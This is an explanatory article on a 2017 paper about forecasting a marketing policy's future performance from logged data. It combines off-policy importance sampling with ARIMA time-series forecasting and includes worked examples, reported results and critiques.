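# Forecasting a marketing policy's future performance from past data: Mohammad Ghavamzadeh's 2017 work with Thomas, Theocharous, Durugkar and Brunskill

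## Predicting a marketing policy's results from another policy's records

Before a company adopts a new rule for choosing which promotions to show on its website, it may want to know how many orders the rule would bring. Its records, however, come from visits that took place under the old rule. Estimating the new rule's performance from these records is called off-policy evaluation, a part of reinforcement learning (the study of how a system can learn from rewards which actions to take). In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to do this when customers and markets keep changing. Their method estimates how the new rule would have performed in each past period, then uses a standard forecasting model to extend that series into the future.

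The paper has five authors: Philip Thomas and Emma Brunskill of Carnegie Mellon University, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Adobe Research, and Ishan Durugkar of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Ghavamzadeh is listed third, but the paper doesn't state who did what, so the credit is joint. Thomas and colleagues published it in the proceedings of the 2017 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), on pages 4740 to 4745, as part of the Innovative Applications conference, IAAI-17. IAAI-17 had one track for systems already in use and another for "emerging" applications, which had a prospective practical use. AAAI's *The Twenty-Ninth Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2017) lists the paper as emerging. The paper presents a method and tests on companies' data, but no running product.

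### The marketing problem in the terms of reinforcement learning

When someone opens the company's page, the site already has some information about them, such as their interests, past travel and perhaps income. This information is the state, and the promotion the site then displays is the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, if a visitor has been looking at beach hotels, a policy might show a beach discount with probability 0.7 and a city-break offer with probability 0.3. The reward is a number that scores the outcome, usually 1 if the visitor clicks on the promotion and 0 if not.

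An episode is one complete interaction. In the bandit setting, that is a single visit, so a customer who comes back the next day counts as a new person. In the full reinforcement learning setting, it is one customer's whole sequence of visits, so a click next week can be credited to a promotion shown today. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization*, capped this sequence at 20 visits because few customers in their data made more.

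The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a customer who ignores the first promotion and clicks on the second and third produces a return of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. With γ = 1, the return is the number of clicks. A single episode is weak evidence about a policy because most visitors click on nothing, so the measure of performance is the expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes that could occur under the policy, weighted by their probability.

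Each setting has its own version of this measure. Click-through rate is clicks divided by visits, and lifetime value is clicks divided by visitors. The two can rank policies in opposite orders. *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, by Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, shows this with a small example. Under the first policy, half of the visitors click and nobody returns, so both measures equal 0.5. Under the second, four visitors make 17 visits in total and click six times, so the click-through rate drops to 6/17, or 0.35, while lifetime value rises to 6/4, or 1.5. This pattern might occur on a car maker's site that opened with a finance offer and a service deal and kept the discount on the car for a later visit.

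In 2017, Thomas and colleagues used a third measure, orders per visit, reasoning that a click without a sale does not in itself benefit the company. Like the click-through rate, this measure divides by the number of visits, so a policy that leads customers to come back several times before they buy can look worse than it is.

### Why a company estimates before it switches

The company could test the new policy on some of its visitors and count the orders, but a bad policy loses sales for as long as the test runs, and a learning algorithm can produce many candidate policies. The company can use its records of past visits at no further cost.

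The records come from the behavior policy, which was running when the data was collected. The policy whose performance the company wants to predict is the evaluation policy. For each visit, the log contains only the visitor's response to the promotion shown. But if the behavior policy chose promotions partly at random, the log will also include the promotions that the evaluation policy favors, though less often than the evaluation policy would show them. Off-policy evaluation corrects for this difference by giving those visits larger importance weights. If the behavior policy never showed a promotion, the log has no responses to it that could be reweighted.

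A wrong estimate costs money whether it is too high or too low. Suppose a site has 200,000 visits a day and 0.020 orders per visit, which makes 4,000 orders a day. If the estimate for a new policy is 0.022 and the true rate is 0.018, the company switches expecting 400 extra orders a day and loses 400 instead. Underestimating a good policy is harder to notice, because the company keeps the old policy and can't tell from later sales how many orders it gave up.

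Companies still use past records to predict how a new policy will perform. In *Next Best Action*, Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026) used 68 weeks of records from the ride-hailing company Lyft to evaluate a new policy for handing out ride coupons. They derived the policy from the first 52 weeks and scored it with a model of customer behavior fitted to the last 16. They estimated that it would raise lifetime value by 19% over the historical coupon policy. They treated this figure as a reason to choose the policy for a live test, which is about as much as such an estimate can support.

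### Guarantees for an environment that stays the same

A manager can't tell from an estimate alone how reliable it is. In 2015 Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, working at Adobe, published several papers that replaced the estimate with a lower bound, which the new policy's true performance will meet or exceed with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) set out the original method in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. The main obstacle was that a few reweighted records can take enormous values, and textbook inequalities for bounding an average become looser as the largest possible value grows. In their marketing test, one of these inequalities never gave a lower bound above −22 clicks per customer, even though the true value cannot be negative. They solved this by capping the extreme values. Capping can only lower the average, so a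 lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one.

The test used a simulator that Adobe had built from the website data of a Fortune 50 company. Simulated customers clicked an average of 0.0765 times under the existing policy and 0.086 times under the new one, a gain of about 12%. From the records of two million simulated customers, all under the old policy, the method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 for the new policy. This was enough to establish an improvement, though Thomas and colleagues remarked that such a small one might not justify the cost of switching. With three million more customers, the bound rose to 0.0803. The samples were large for such a modest difference, but the real site received hundreds of thousands of visitors a day.

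Theocharous and colleagues applied the approach to real advertising records from two banks and presented the results at the IJCAI conference later that year. The first bank's campaign ran for a month with seven offers and about 200,000 interactions, some 20,000 of which came from a strategy that picked offers at random. The second bank had twelve offers and four million interactions, 250,000 of them from random offers. They trained one policy to win the immediate click and another to maximize clicks over a customer's whole sequence of visits, then used the random records to compute lower bounds for both. On both banks' data, the short-sighted policy did best by click-through rate and the long-term policy did best by lifetime value. The lifetime-value result is more impressive because only about 5% of the visits were return visits, which gave the long-term policy little to learn from. Both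 results were computed from past records alone, without a live trial.

They also compared three ways of computing the bound. The capped method needs no doubtful assumption and gives the most cautious bound. Student's t-test gives a tighter bound but assumes that the average of the estimates follows a bell curve. The bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the data to see how much the average varies, was tighter still, but according to Theocharous and colleagues it relies on the false assumption that future returns will have the same distribution as past ones.

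All three rely on some version of that assumption. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) extended the method from judging a policy to finding one. Their algorithm searches part of the data for a promising candidate, tests that single candidate on the rest, and either returns it if it passes or reports that it found none. The guarantee requires the mechanisms that produce visitors, responses and rewards to stay the same over time. Where they change, the stated probabilities hold only approximately. The researchers suggested that in a changing environment, the bell-curve assumption might be a minor problem compared with this one. They noted that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day to limit the damage. Reviewing Adobe's work in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) called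 the unchanging environment a "critical assumption" of these earlier results.

The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance variation in which customers visited, not for the possibility that next month's customers will behave differently. A bound computed from winter records can be valid for winter and still be wrong for June.

### An environment that changes between episodes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R that gives the reward. In marketing, P and R describe how customers behave, such as whether they click, buy or come back. Both functions stay the same from one episode to the next. The model can represent change within an episode, because the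 modeler can include the time step in the state, but it cannot represent a public that likes a product less this year than last.

Thomas and colleagues made room by replacing the two functions with two sequences, P₀, P₁, P₂, … and R₀, R₁, R₂, …, one pair for each episode. They numbered the episodes with the Greek letter ι (iota). A process of this kind is nonstationary, and a policy's performance in it depends on when the company uses it:

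J(π, ι) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴸ⁻¹r_{L−1} | π, P_ι, R_ι ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps of the episode, L is the largest number of steps, and E is the expected value. J(π, ι) is the expected return of policy π in episode ι, given how customers behave in that episode. For each policy, J is constant in a stationary environment but varies over time in a nonstationary one. The definition allows this variation to depend on earlier events, including the company's own past promotions.

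The company has records of n episodes, numbered 0 to n − 1, and wants to predict J(πₑ, n), the performance of the evaluation policy πₑ in the next episode. More visitors and better weighting can improve estimates of how πₑ would have performed in past episodes, but predicting the next one also requires some regularity in how the environment changes.

Thomas and colleagues did not assume that the environment changes in any particular way, and they acknowledged that the difficulty of forecasting ranges from trivial to hopeless. Forecasting is easiest when the environment drifts slowly, as a robot's does when its parts wear, because recent episodes are a good guide to the next. Marketing can also produce sudden jumps. Performance may hold steady for a long time until press coverage changes what the public thinks of a product. Forecasters cannot predict such a jump from past estimates, but they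 can adjust quickly once it has happened. A real market may well combine jumps with drift. Forecasting is hardest when the transition and reward functions are drawn afresh for every episode, either at random from a wide range or by an adversary. Past episodes then have little or no bearing on the next, and accurate prediction may be impossible.

### Why the average of past estimates lags

Off-policy evaluation can produce one estimate of the evaluation policy's performance for each past episode. These estimates, in chronological order, form the estimate series. The usual practice, the standard average, is to use the mean of the whole series as the prediction for the next episode. This is sensible if the environment is stationary, because all the estimates are then of the same quantity and their errors tend to cancel.

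When a policy's performance trends up or down, each episode's estimate measures a different value. Suppose that performance follows a straight line, J(πₑ, ι) = a + bι, and that every estimate is exactly right. The mean of the estimates over episodes 0 to n − 1 is a + b(n − 1)/2, the performance at the midpoint of the record. Performance in the next episode, n, is a + bn, so using the mean as the prediction gives an error of b(n + 1)/2, which grows in size with every episode the company adds.

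If a policy starts at 0.040 orders per visit and loses 0.0002 a day, with one estimate made each day, the standard average after 100 days is 0.0301, while the true figure for the next day is 0.0200. After 150 days the average is 0.0251 and the true figure is 0.0100, so the gap has widened from about 0.010 to about 0.015. When performance rises instead, the prediction is too low for the same reason. Thomas and colleagues called this behavior reactive, because the average moves in the right direction only after performance changes and never catches up while the trend lasts.

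Sudden jumps also cause a lag, but of a different shape. If a policy brings 0.020 orders per visit for 300 days and then jumps to 0.030, the standard average 30 days later is only 0.0209. It has covered about a tenth of the distance because it includes 300 days at the old rate and only 30 at the new one.

Averaging only the latest estimates reduces the lag but doesn't remove it. In the falling example, a mean of the last 20 days would miss by 0.0021 instead of 0.0101. Estimates from reweighted records are also so noisy that a mean of 20 varies much more than a mean of 100. Thomas and colleagues kept the older estimates and used their order, which an average ignores.

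## How the forecast is made, step by step

Thomas and colleagues called their procedure time series prediction, or TSP. Its inputs are the evaluation policy, the record of past episodes and a forecasting algorithm of the user's choice. TSP combines off-policy evaluation with time series forecasting. Both existed before 2017, and Thomas and colleagues described the idea of joining them as obvious in retrospect. Their eight-line pseudocode does not specify which estimator to use, how to group the episodes or which forecasting model to fit, and the quality of a forecast depends largely on those choices.

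### Step 1: the log

For every visit, the log must include the visitor's state, the promotion shown, the reward, and the probability with which the behavior policy chose that promotion. The site should store this probability when it makes the choice, because the company may later overwrite the policy that produced it. The behavior policy can change over time. Thomas and colleagues paired each episode with the policy that generated it, so a company that retrains its policy every day can still use all its past data.

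The behavior policy must also have had some chance of showing every promotion that the evaluation policy would show to the same kind of visitor. Suppose promotion A brings 0.04 orders per visit and promotion B brings 0.02, and the evaluation policy shows A 80% of the time and B otherwise. Its true performance is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.036. If the behavior policy showed only A, every visit in the log gets a weight of 0.8/1, and the estimate settles at 0.032 however many visits there are, because it omits the 0.004 that B contributes. The company can detect this failure because importance weights average 1 when the log covers everything the evaluation policy would do, and here they average 0.8.

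### Step 2: an estimate for each episode

Suppose that on a day with 1,000 visits, the behavior policy showed A or B with equal probability, and each appeared 500 times. A brought 20 orders and B brought 10, so the recorded rate is 0.030 orders per visit. The evaluation policy would show A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Visits shown A therefore get an importance weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and visits shown B get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The reweighted total is 20 × 1.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 36 orders, so the estimate for the evaluation policy is 0.036 orders per visit.

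In this example, the company could have skipped the weights and averaged the two promotions' order rates in the new proportions. That works because neither policy depends on who the visitor is. Real policies do, so the same promotion can have a weight of 1.6 for one visitor and 0.3 for another. Importance sampling accounts for these differences without sorting the visitors into types.

For an episode with L steps, the importance sampling estimate multiplies the ratios for all the actions and applies the product to the whole return:

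IS = [πₑ(a₀|s₀)/π_b(a₀|s₀)] × … × [πₑ(a_{L−1}|s_{L−1})/π_b(a_{L−1}|s_{L−1})] × (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴸ⁻¹r_{L−1})

Here π_b is the behavior policy, and πₑ(a₀|s₀) is the probability that the evaluation policy takes action a₀ in state s₀. The estimate is unbiased, which means that its expected value equals the evaluation policy's true performance. For a single visit in state s, the expected value is a sum over the possible promotions:

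Σₐ π_b(a|s) × [πₑ(a|s)/π_b(a|s)] × E[r|s, a] = Σₐ πₑ(a|s) × E[r|s, a]

The behavior policy's probabilities cancel, leaving the expected reward under the evaluation policy. In a longer episode the same thing happens at every step. The customer's own probabilities of clicking, buying or returning after a given promotion don't depend on which policy chose it, so they drop out of the ratio, and the company needs no model of its customers. (The 2017 paper has a misprint at this point. Its equation for unbiasedness gives the expected value as J(π_b), the performance of the behavior policy, where Thomas and colleagues meant J(πₑ).)

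TSP depends on the estimates being unbiased. The forecasting algorithm takes only estimates as input and predicts the expected value of the next one. Without bias, that expected value is also the policy's performance in the next episode.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any one day. With order rates of 4% and 2%, the typical chance error in the estimate from 1,000 visits is about 0.007, more than the 0.006 difference between 0.036 and the recorded 0.030. With 200,000 visits, it would be about 0.0005.

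The estimate is much noisier when an episode is a customer's whole sequence of visits, because the weights multiply across visits. A customer who saw A on all ten visits has a weight of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, because only one customer in 1,024 gets that sequence under the old policy, while about one in nine would get it under the new one. A customer who saw A five times and B five times has a weight of only 0.11. The weights still average 1 and the estimate is still unbiased, but it depends heavily on whether a few customers happened to buy.

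### The choice of estimator

TSP works with any off-policy estimator, and several are less noisy than ordinary importance sampling. Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios for the actions up to that point, since a promotion shown on the tenth visit can't have caused a click on the third. The click on the third visit then has a maximum weight of 1.6³, about 4.1, instead of 110.

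Weighted importance sampling divides the ordinary importance sampling estimate by the average observed weight. Suppose that chance had favored A on the example day, with 550 visits and 22 orders against 450 visits and 9 orders for B. The order rates are still 4% and 2%, so the correct forecast is still 0.036. Ordinary importance sampling gives (22 × 1.6 + 9 × 0.4)/1,000 = 0.0388, which is too high because it doesn't correct for the extra visits to A. The average weight that day was 1.06, and dividing by it lowers the estimate to 0.0366. Weighting this way introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the data grow.

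The 2017 paper's formula for the weighted version divides every episode's estimate by the average weight over the entire record. Since the divisor is the same for all episodes, it rescales the series without changing the relative ups and downs from day to day. To correct a lopsided day, the company would have to divide by that day's average weight, as in the example.

Doubly robust estimators start from a model's prediction of how customers respond and use the importance weights only to correct the model's mistakes. If a model predicts 0.035 orders per visit for A and 0.025 for B, its forecast for the new policy is 0.033. On the lopsided day, A brought 2.75 more orders than the model predicted and B brought 2.25 fewer. The correction is (2.75 × 1.6 − 2.25 × 0.4)/1,000 = 0.0035, and the final estimate is 0.0365. Although the model was wrong about both promotions, the weights multiply its small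 errors instead of whole orders, so chance affects the estimate less.

*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) introduced a weighted doubly robust estimator, which has a little bias but less variance, and MAGIC, which blends that estimator with a purely model-based prediction. In their simulations, MAGIC often had a mean squared error orders of magnitude below that of earlier methods. This advantage might shrink in a changing market, because a model fitted to two-year-old visits predicts how customers behaved two years ago, and blending it in could shift the latest estimates toward that past behavior.

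Thomas and colleagues treated the choice of estimator as a side issue and used ordinary importance sampling in all their tests. This kept the comparison between forecasting methods simple, but it probably made their series noisier than necessary, at least where the two policies differed.

### Step 3: grouping episodes into periods

In the pseudocode, each episode is one unit of time. If an episode is a single visit, the series is almost all zeros, with an occasional 1.6 or 0.4 where someone placed an order, and a fall in the order rate from 0.036 to 0.034 would be invisible. In practice, Thomas and colleagues averaged the estimates over longer stretches. They grouped the 20,000 episodes of their simulation into blocks of 100, giving a series of 200 points. For the company data, they plotted two of the three series by day and the third by hour.

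Longer periods give a smoother series, but they leave fewer points and show changes later. At 1,000 visits a day, grouping by week cuts the typical error of each point from about 0.007 to 0.0027. But a year then gives only 52 points, and a change on a Monday doesn't show up fully until the following week's figure. The period also determines what the model predicts, since a model fitted to weekly averages predicts next week's average, not tomorrow's.

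Calendar periods also contain different numbers of visits, so the estimate for a quiet Sunday is noisier than the one for a busy Friday. Standard ARIMA models assume that the random errors have the same variance in every period. Blocks with a fixed number of visits avoid this problem, but they cover different lengths of time, so daily and weekly patterns no longer repeat at regular intervals. When an episode is a customer's whole sequence of visits, the company must also decide which date to assign it. If it uses the date of the first visit, the latest periods stay incomplete until those customers' sequences have ended.

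### Step 4: checking whether there is anything to forecast

Before using a forecasting model, Thomas and colleagues wanted to establish that performance really was changing. They used the autocorrelation function, which measures how strongly the values in a series resemble the values h periods earlier:

ACF_h = E[(X_{t+h} − μ)(X_t − μ)] / E[(X_t − μ)²]

X_t is the estimate for period t, μ is the mean of the series, and h is the lag. If days above the mean tend to be followed by more days above the mean, the value at lag 1 is positive and at most 1. If the days are unrelated, it is close to 0.

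Thomas and colleagues wrote that the autocorrelation of a stationary series drops to zero fairly quickly as the lag grows, while that of a nonstationary series decreases slowly. Their plots have two dotted lines around zero. As a rule of thumb, they took values outside the lines as a sign of nonstationarity and values inside as insufficient evidence for it.

A series can cross these lines and still be stationary. Limits of this kind lie at about ±1.96/√N for a series of N points, or ±0.14 for 200 points. NIST's *Autocorrelation Plot*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains that fixed-width limits test for randomness, meaning that the data have no dependence on time at all. Suppose a policy's daily performance fluctuates around 0.030, and each day carries over 0.9 of the previous day's deviation plus a new random change. The mean and the size of the fluctuations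 never change, so the series is stationary. Yet its autocorrelation is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 at lag 5, about four times the limit, and it stays above 0.14 through lag 18.

Part of the trouble is that "nonstationary" has two meanings. Thomas and colleagues' definition makes this example nonstationary because customers' responses change daily, but a statistician would call the series stationary because the changes follow a fixed pattern around a fixed mean. The check can therefore detect that something carries over from day to day, but it can't distinguish a temporary swing from a lasting trend. This may not matter much for tomorrow's forecast. If today's figure is 0.040, the best prediction for tomorrow is 0.039, and a good forecasting model will beat the standard average whether the change is a swing or a trend. The difference matters a great deal for next month's forecast, because by then a swing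 of this kind will have almost disappeared, while a trend will have continued.

Noise can also hide a real change. If reweighting noise makes up 90% of the variance in the example series, the autocorrelation at lag 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.09, which is inside the lines. A few values will also cross the lines by chance, about one lag in twenty according to NIST. IBM's *Guide to ACF PACF plots* advises that an analyst can ignore an isolated significant value, preferably one at a high lag. The check is useful for a first look at the series, but the tests in the forecasting software are a better basis for deciding about trends.

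### Step 5: the forecast

Thomas and colleagues used ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models. Three numbers, p, d and q, describe each model, one for each part of the name. Nau's *Introduction to ARIMA models* (2014) explains these numbers in terms of a series that the forecaster first makes stationary and then predicts from its own past.

"Integrated" refers to differencing. With d = 1, the model predicts the change from one period to the next instead of the level, and adds the predicted change to the last value. Differencing removes a steady trend. For example, a series that falls by 0.002 every day has constant changes. With d = 2, the model predicts the change in the change.

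The autoregressive part uses the last p values of the series, or its last p changes if d is 1. If half of each change tends to carry over to the next and the series has just fallen from 0.030 to 0.028, the model predicts a further fall of 0.001, to 0.027.

The moving average part uses the last q forecast errors, not an average of recent values as its name suggests. If the model predicted 0.028 and the estimate was 0.033, the error is 0.005. A model with d = 1 and q = 1 might treat 60% of that error as noise and predict 0.033 − 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.030 for the next day. This part is useful for off-policy estimates because much of any forecast error is likely to be noise.

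Several simple forecasting methods are special cases of ARIMA. As Nau points out, a model with a constant term and p, d and q all zero forecasts the mean of the series. TSP with ARIMA therefore includes the standard average, and the software can use it when the series shows no pattern. With d = 1, p and q zero, and no constant, the forecast is the last value. Adding a constant to that model makes the forecast the last value plus the average change.

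Thomas and colleagues used the forecast package for the programming language R, which selects an ARIMA model automatically with the step-wise algorithm that Hyndman and Khandakar described in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* in 2008. The package first chooses d by testing whether the series lacks a stable level, taking differences if it does, and testing again. By default, it runs these tests at the 5% level and allows at most two rounds of differencing, according to R Documentation's *Number of differences required for a stationary series*. It then chooses p, q and the constant using Akaike's information criterion, a score that favors a close fit to past data and penalizes every extra parameter.

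Trying every combination could mean fitting hundreds of models, so the search starts from a few simple ones, makes small changes and keeps whichever model scores best. Users can request a full search, but it can be very slow, especially for seasonal models, according to R Documentation's *auto.arima*. Seasonal models also compare each value with the one a full cycle earlier, such as the same weekday last week. Thomas and colleagues did not report which models the package selected for their data.

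### Five days of estimates

Suppose the estimates for five days are 0.036, 0.034, 0.032, 0.030 and 0.028, with no noise, and the policy's true performance on the sixth day will be 0.026. The standard average gives a forecast of 0.032, which is too high because of the lag described earlier. Using the last value as the forecast gives 0.028, which is one day out of date. Adding the average daily change, −0.002, to the last value gives exactly 0.026.

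If noise raises the fifth estimate to 0.033 while the true performance keeps falling as before, the average and the last value both forecast 0.033. The average change shrinks to (0.033 − 0.036)/4 = −0.00075, so the rule that was exactly right before now predicts 0.03225. A straight line fitted to all five points predicts 0.030, which is closer but still off by 0.004.

| Forecasting rule | Without noise | Fifth value 0.033 | Share of an error in the last value that enters the forecast |
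|---|---|---|---|
| Standard average | 0.032 | 0.033 | 20% |
| Last value | 0.028 | 0.033 | 100% |
| Last value plus average change | 0.026 | 0.03225 | 125% |
| Fitted straight line | 0.026 | 0.030 | 80% |

The last column explains the results. Only a fifth of the error in the last value carries into the standard average, but the average lags the trend by 0.006 even without noise. Adding the average change removes this lag but magnifies the noise, because the last value is counted both as the starting point and in the estimate of the trend. The straight line's slope depends on all five points, which reduces the error somewhat. With 100 points instead of five, only about 4% of an error in the last value would carry into the line's forecast, provided that performance had really followed a straight line throughout.

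Whether 0.033 is noise depends on how many visits it is based on. At 1,000 visits a day, an error of 0.005 is smaller than the typical error of about 0.007, and a forecaster should expect several like it every week. At 200,000 visits, it would be roughly ten times the typical error, so a real jump in performance would be more likely, and the best forecast for the sixth day would be close to 0.033. The forecasting model has only the five numbers, without the visit counts, and five numbers are too few to distinguish the two cases.

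## How accurate the forecasts were

Thomas and colleagues first looked for evidence that a policy's performance changes enough to make the standard average misleading, using three years of records from one Adobe customer's website. For simplicity, they made the evaluation policy identical to the behavior policy, so every importance weight was 1 and the estimates were simply the site's recorded orders per visit. The rate rose considerably over the three years. A t-test comparing the first 500 days with the next 500 gave a p-value below 0.005, meaning that if the true rate had been the same in both periods, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 tries.

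This calculation assumes that daily sales are independent, but good days tend to follow good days, so 500 days contain less information than 500 independent observations. If each day carried over 0.9 of the previous day's deviation from the mean, 500 days would contain only about as much information as 26 independent observations, and the true standard error would be more than four times the one in the test. A result that only just reached 0.005 would then be unremarkable. The long climb in the plot is more persuasive than the p-value, though it doesn't show the cause. If the site improved its own promotions during those years, part of the rise came from the policy rather than the market.

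In their 2020 review, Theocharous and colleagues gave an example in which the two policies differed. They evaluated a new policy on about 300,000 episodes recorded over several days on the website of a hotel and entertainment company. The estimated click-through rate started at 0.1, fell almost to zero near the middle of the record and then rose back close to its starting level. A t-test comparing the first 100,000 episodes with the next 60,000 gave p = 1.6 × 10⁻³³. Dependence between visits may make the p-value far too small, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference. The same kind of test detected no change in data from a bank.

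### Scoring forecasts without the true values

Thomas and colleagues compared TSP with the standard average by going through each series one period at a time and using both methods to predict the next value from the earlier data alone. They measured each method's accuracy by its root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between its predictions and the estimates for those periods. They used estimates as the targets because they couldn't determine the evaluation policy's true performance from a company's records.

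The target is therefore noisy, and even a perfect forecast would have an error above zero. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that it affects all methods nearly equally. To see why, write the target as y = J + ε, where J is the true performance and ε is the noise in the estimate. If ε averages zero and is independent of the earlier data, then for any prediction ŷ

E[(ŷ − y)²] = E[(ŷ − J)²] + Var(ε)

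The last term is the same for both methods, so it doesn't change the difference between their squared errors, but it brings the ratio of their RMSEs closer to 1. Suppose one method typically misses the true performance by 0.001 and the other by 0.004, and the noise is 0.003. The measured RMSEs are then 0.0032 and 0.005, so the better method looks only 1.6 times as accurate when it is actually four times as accurate. If the noise is independent, the percentage improvements in the paper are, if anything, too low.

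The researchers also used the noisy estimates in simulation, where they could have avoided this problem by running the evaluation policy many times at each stage and measuring its true performance.

### The results

The simulation was a modified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to gain momentum. In the usual version each time step costs one point, so a return of −400 means that the car needed 400 steps. Thomas and colleagues imitated mechanical wear by multiplying the car's acceleration in episode ι by

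δ = 1 − (ι / (1.8 × 20,000))²

The car had lost about 8% of its acceleration after 10,000 episodes and about 31% after 20,000. The behavior policy was nearly random, and the evaluation policy was mediocre. With the episodes grouped into 200 blocks of 100, the estimates fell from around −400 to around −650.

The other three tests used records from large companies' websites. For companies 1 and 2, the series was daily orders per visit over 1,095 days. For company 3, a bank, it was the hourly click-through rate over about 200 hours.

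| Test | RMSE of TSP | RMSE of standard average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 17.201 | 68.152 | 75% |
| Company 1 | 0.00334 | 0.006811 | 51% |
| Company 2 | 0.000248 | 0.00029 | 14% |
| Company 3 | 0.012 | 0.012 | none visible |

The two methods' published errors for company 3 are identical, though rounding could hide a difference of up to about 8% in either direction. Thomas and colleagues first wrote that TSP had lower errors for all three companies, but their later description, that the two methods perform similarly for company 3, is the accurate one. The tie is mildly encouraging for TSP, because company 3's performance hardly changed and the forecasting model did not visibly increase the error.

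Ghavamzadeh and his coauthors also concluded that nonstationarity appears to be the main source of error when marketers use the standard approach. This is plausible only for company 1, where TSP removed 76% of the squared error. TSP removed 27% for company 2 and no measurable amount for company 3.

### Forecasting or just forgetting

The tests compared TSP only with the standard average, which is easy to beat when performance has a trend. A company that distrusts old data would more likely average the last few weeks. TSP can beat the standard average either by extrapolating or by giving old estimates less weight, and the tests don't separate these two effects.

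In mountain car, the estimates fell by about 250 over 200 blocks, or 1.25 per block. At that pace, the mean of the last five blocks lags by only about 3.75. TSP's RMSE was 17, so the noise in a block can't have been much higher than that. The five-block mean would therefore have an RMSE of roughly 19, compared with 68 for the standard average. Averaging the last five blocks would probably have achieved nearly all of TSP's improvement without any forecasting.

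*When People Change their Mind* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2019) tested such averages on simulated recommendation tasks built from public data on music listening (LastFM) and website bookmarks (Delicious). The simulated user's tastes moved through those of ten groups over a million interactions. One estimator averaged only the most recent records, and another gave each record less weight as it aged. Because the environment was simulated, the researchers could run each candidate policy 20,000 times at a given moment and compare the estimates with the policy's true performance.

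| LastFM, mean squared error | Gradual change | Abrupt change | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all history | 0.0060 | 0.0078 | 0.0012 |
| Recent records only | 0.0017 | 0.0030 | 0.0017 |
| Declining weights | 0.0015 | 0.0030 | 0.0014 |

Under gradual change, declining weights cut the RMSE (the square root of these figures) by 49%, about as much as TSP did for company 1. The data sets are too different to show which method is better, but relying on recent data can clearly produce a gain of this size by itself. When nothing changes, it increases the error because the estimator discards useful records. The comparison also somewhat favors the recency methods. Jagerman and colleagues chose the window length and the rate of decline by searching for the lowest error, which a company can't do without knowing the true values. They also estimated present performance, not the next period's.

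Critics of the 2017 paper said that its marketing data were private, so others could not reproduce the results, and that its method was too slow for more than a few thousand time points. The complaint about reproducibility still stands, but grouping visits into periods largely answers the one about speed, since three years of daily periods make 1,095 points however many people visit.

### Other gaps in the 2017 tests

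Every forecast was for only one step ahead, the next day for companies 1 and 2 and the next hour for company 3. But a company that adopts a policy usually keeps it for weeks. If performance changes by an unpredictable amount each day, independently of the day before, the error due to these changes grows with the square root of the number of days ahead, so it is 5.3 times as large after 28 days as after one.

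It is also unclear how much off-policy evaluation the company tests involved, because Thomas and colleagues described the data as a mixture of on-policy and off-policy records without giving the proportions. Where the new policy was the same as the old one, the task was ordinary sales forecasting. The forecasts might be less accurate for a new policy that differs a lot from the old one, because reweighting adds noise.

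Another doubt is whether the targets overlapped, since they were moving averages of the estimates over a short interval. The mountain car blocks didn't overlap, but the paper doesn't specify whether the averages for companies 1 and 2 did. Suppose performance never changes and the target is a seven-day average, updated daily. Consecutive targets then share six of their seven days, along with the noise from those days. A method that just repeats the last target would have an RMSE about 47% below that of the standard average, even though there is nothing to forecast. With this overlap, the noise in the target isn't independent of the earlier data, so the argument that it affects both methods equally fails.

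Overlap could explain all of TSP's 14% advantage for company 2. It is less likely to explain all of the 51% advantage for company 1, because the large changes in that company's order rate would make the standard average lag even without overlap. Company 3's autocorrelations are too small for its targets to have overlapped much, and TSP had no advantage there.

### Fitting a curve to time: Prognosticator

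Later work put the general idea through harder tests. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, introduced Prognosticator, which searches for a policy with a high forecast instead of evaluating one that already exists. Thomas was again among the authors. The forecasting part resembles TSP so closely that Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, called the two estimators essentially the same. There is one important difference. ARIMA predicts a series from its own recent values and errors, while Prognosticator fits a curve with time as the only input:

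Ĵ(n + h) = ψ(n + h) (ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹ Ψᵀ Y

Y is the list of past estimates, n is the number of the latest episode, and h is how many episodes ahead the forecast is. ψ(t) is a list of functions of time, and Ψ contains ψ(t) for each past episode. With ψ(t) = (t, 1), the formula fits a straight line by least squares. Chandak and colleagues used sines and cosines, which can fit more complicated curves.

The forecast is a weighted sum of the past estimates. For a straight line fitted to five daily estimates, the weights for the sixth day are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The negative weights make extrapolation possible. A low estimate on the first day raises the forecast because it implies a steeper climb since then. An average of recent values has no negative weights, so it can never predict a value above the highest one it includes.

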